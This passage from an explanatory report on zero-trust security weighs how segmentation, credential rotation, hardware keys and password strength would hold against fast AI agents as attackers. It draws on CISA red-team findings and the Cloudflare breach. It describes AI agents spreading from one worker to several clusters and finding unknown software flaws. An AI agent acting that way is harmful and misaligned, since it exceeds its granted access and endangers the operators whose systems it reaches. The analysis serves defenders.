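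Figures for companies come mostly from surveys, whose results depend on what each respondent counts as zero trust. In a Gartner survey from late 2023, 63% of organisations said they had at least partly adopted a zero-trust strategy, but for most of them it covered half or less of their systems. A 2025 survey for Akamai, which sells segmentation software, found that about nine in ten organisations had some form of segmentation and about a third had microsegmentation. By that measure, the invoice agent could still reach other machines on its subnet at most companies.

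CISA's reports help explain why projects stall. One reason is that old systems, such as the second operator's file share, are hard to adapt. Industrial equipment is even harder, and CISA (2026) and other US agencies published a separate zero-trust guide for it in April 2026.

Partial coverage is another reason. The federal agency had an identity system that blocked common ways of reusing stolen logins, but it had never enrolled some powerful accounts, and the testers used those. The first operator had given smart cards to only some of its staff, and the testers moved through the accounts of staff who had none.

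Operators sometimes install a control without turning on enforcement. The second operator's security team knew the software on its web server was outdated, but management accepted the risk. After an outside researcher broke in through that software, the team installed a web application firewall but left it in monitoring mode, where it recorded attacks without blocking them. Starting new rules in monitoring mode is sensible, but someone has to set a date for blocking to begin.

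The work also takes a lot of staff time and disrupts operations. After its breach, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and physically separated its test systems. This was the top priority for much of its technical staff for more than a month. Defenders at the second operator could not have fully removed the testers without shutting down a server that hundreds of other systems depended on. A company can handle these interruptions more easily if it plans for them before an attack.

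Outside help with finding the gaps may become harder to get. In September 2026, CISA announced that it would end six free assessments for infrastructure operators because of concerns about workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*).

### What should hold against a faster attacker

At the second operator, CISA's testers took about two weeks to get from their first machine to a domain controller. The agents at Hugging Face spread from one worker to several clusters in under 13 hours, about 26 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the networks and goals were different, but it is a reason to discount any result that depended on the testers running out of time, such as their failure to reach the first operator's second sensitive system.

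A company should also assume that an agent, unlike the intruder at Cloudflare, will read everything a stolen account can open. If each agent read one ticket a second, 100 agents could read all two million tickets in less than six hours, so nine days would be far too long to wait for an alert.

Strong passwords should hold up well against agents. How fast testers can crack a hashed password depends on their computers, so an agent using the same computers gains little. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every random 16-character password of letters and digits would take about 1.5 billion years. An agent would do better to search for a written copy, which CISA's testers found at most of the organisations.

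Second factors and hardware keys should still protect employees' accounts against an agent that has only found a password. They do much less for programs' accounts, because a program usually can't press a button on a key. Cloudflare had hardware keys, but its intruder got in with a service token. For agents, the evidence from these breaches supports narrowing permissions and replacing tokens quickly more than strengthening staff logins.

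Replacing stolen credentials can fail if even a few are missed. Cloudflare missed four among thousands, and the intruder took days to find out what those four gave access to. An agent could test thousands of stolen credentials in minutes. Tokens that expire automatically are safer because they stop working even if nobody remembers to replace them.

An agent's speed doesn't help it use a route that doesn't exist, so the second operator's industrial network is the most encouraging result for segmentation in CISA's reports. However, readings from the industrial devices did reach a database that the testers controlled, which means some system connects that network to the database. The testers found no way through that system in the time they had, but an attacker that can find new flaws might.

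The largest gap in the evidence is how long a well-configured barrier would last against an attacker looking for unknown flaws. The routes that CISA published relied on known flaws, bad settings and stolen credentials, because those were enough. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory more than once. The federal agency's Solaris section probably would not have contained such an agent either. The testers were confined there only because they lacked passwords, and the network would have let an agent reach every Windows login service and probe it for a way past the password.
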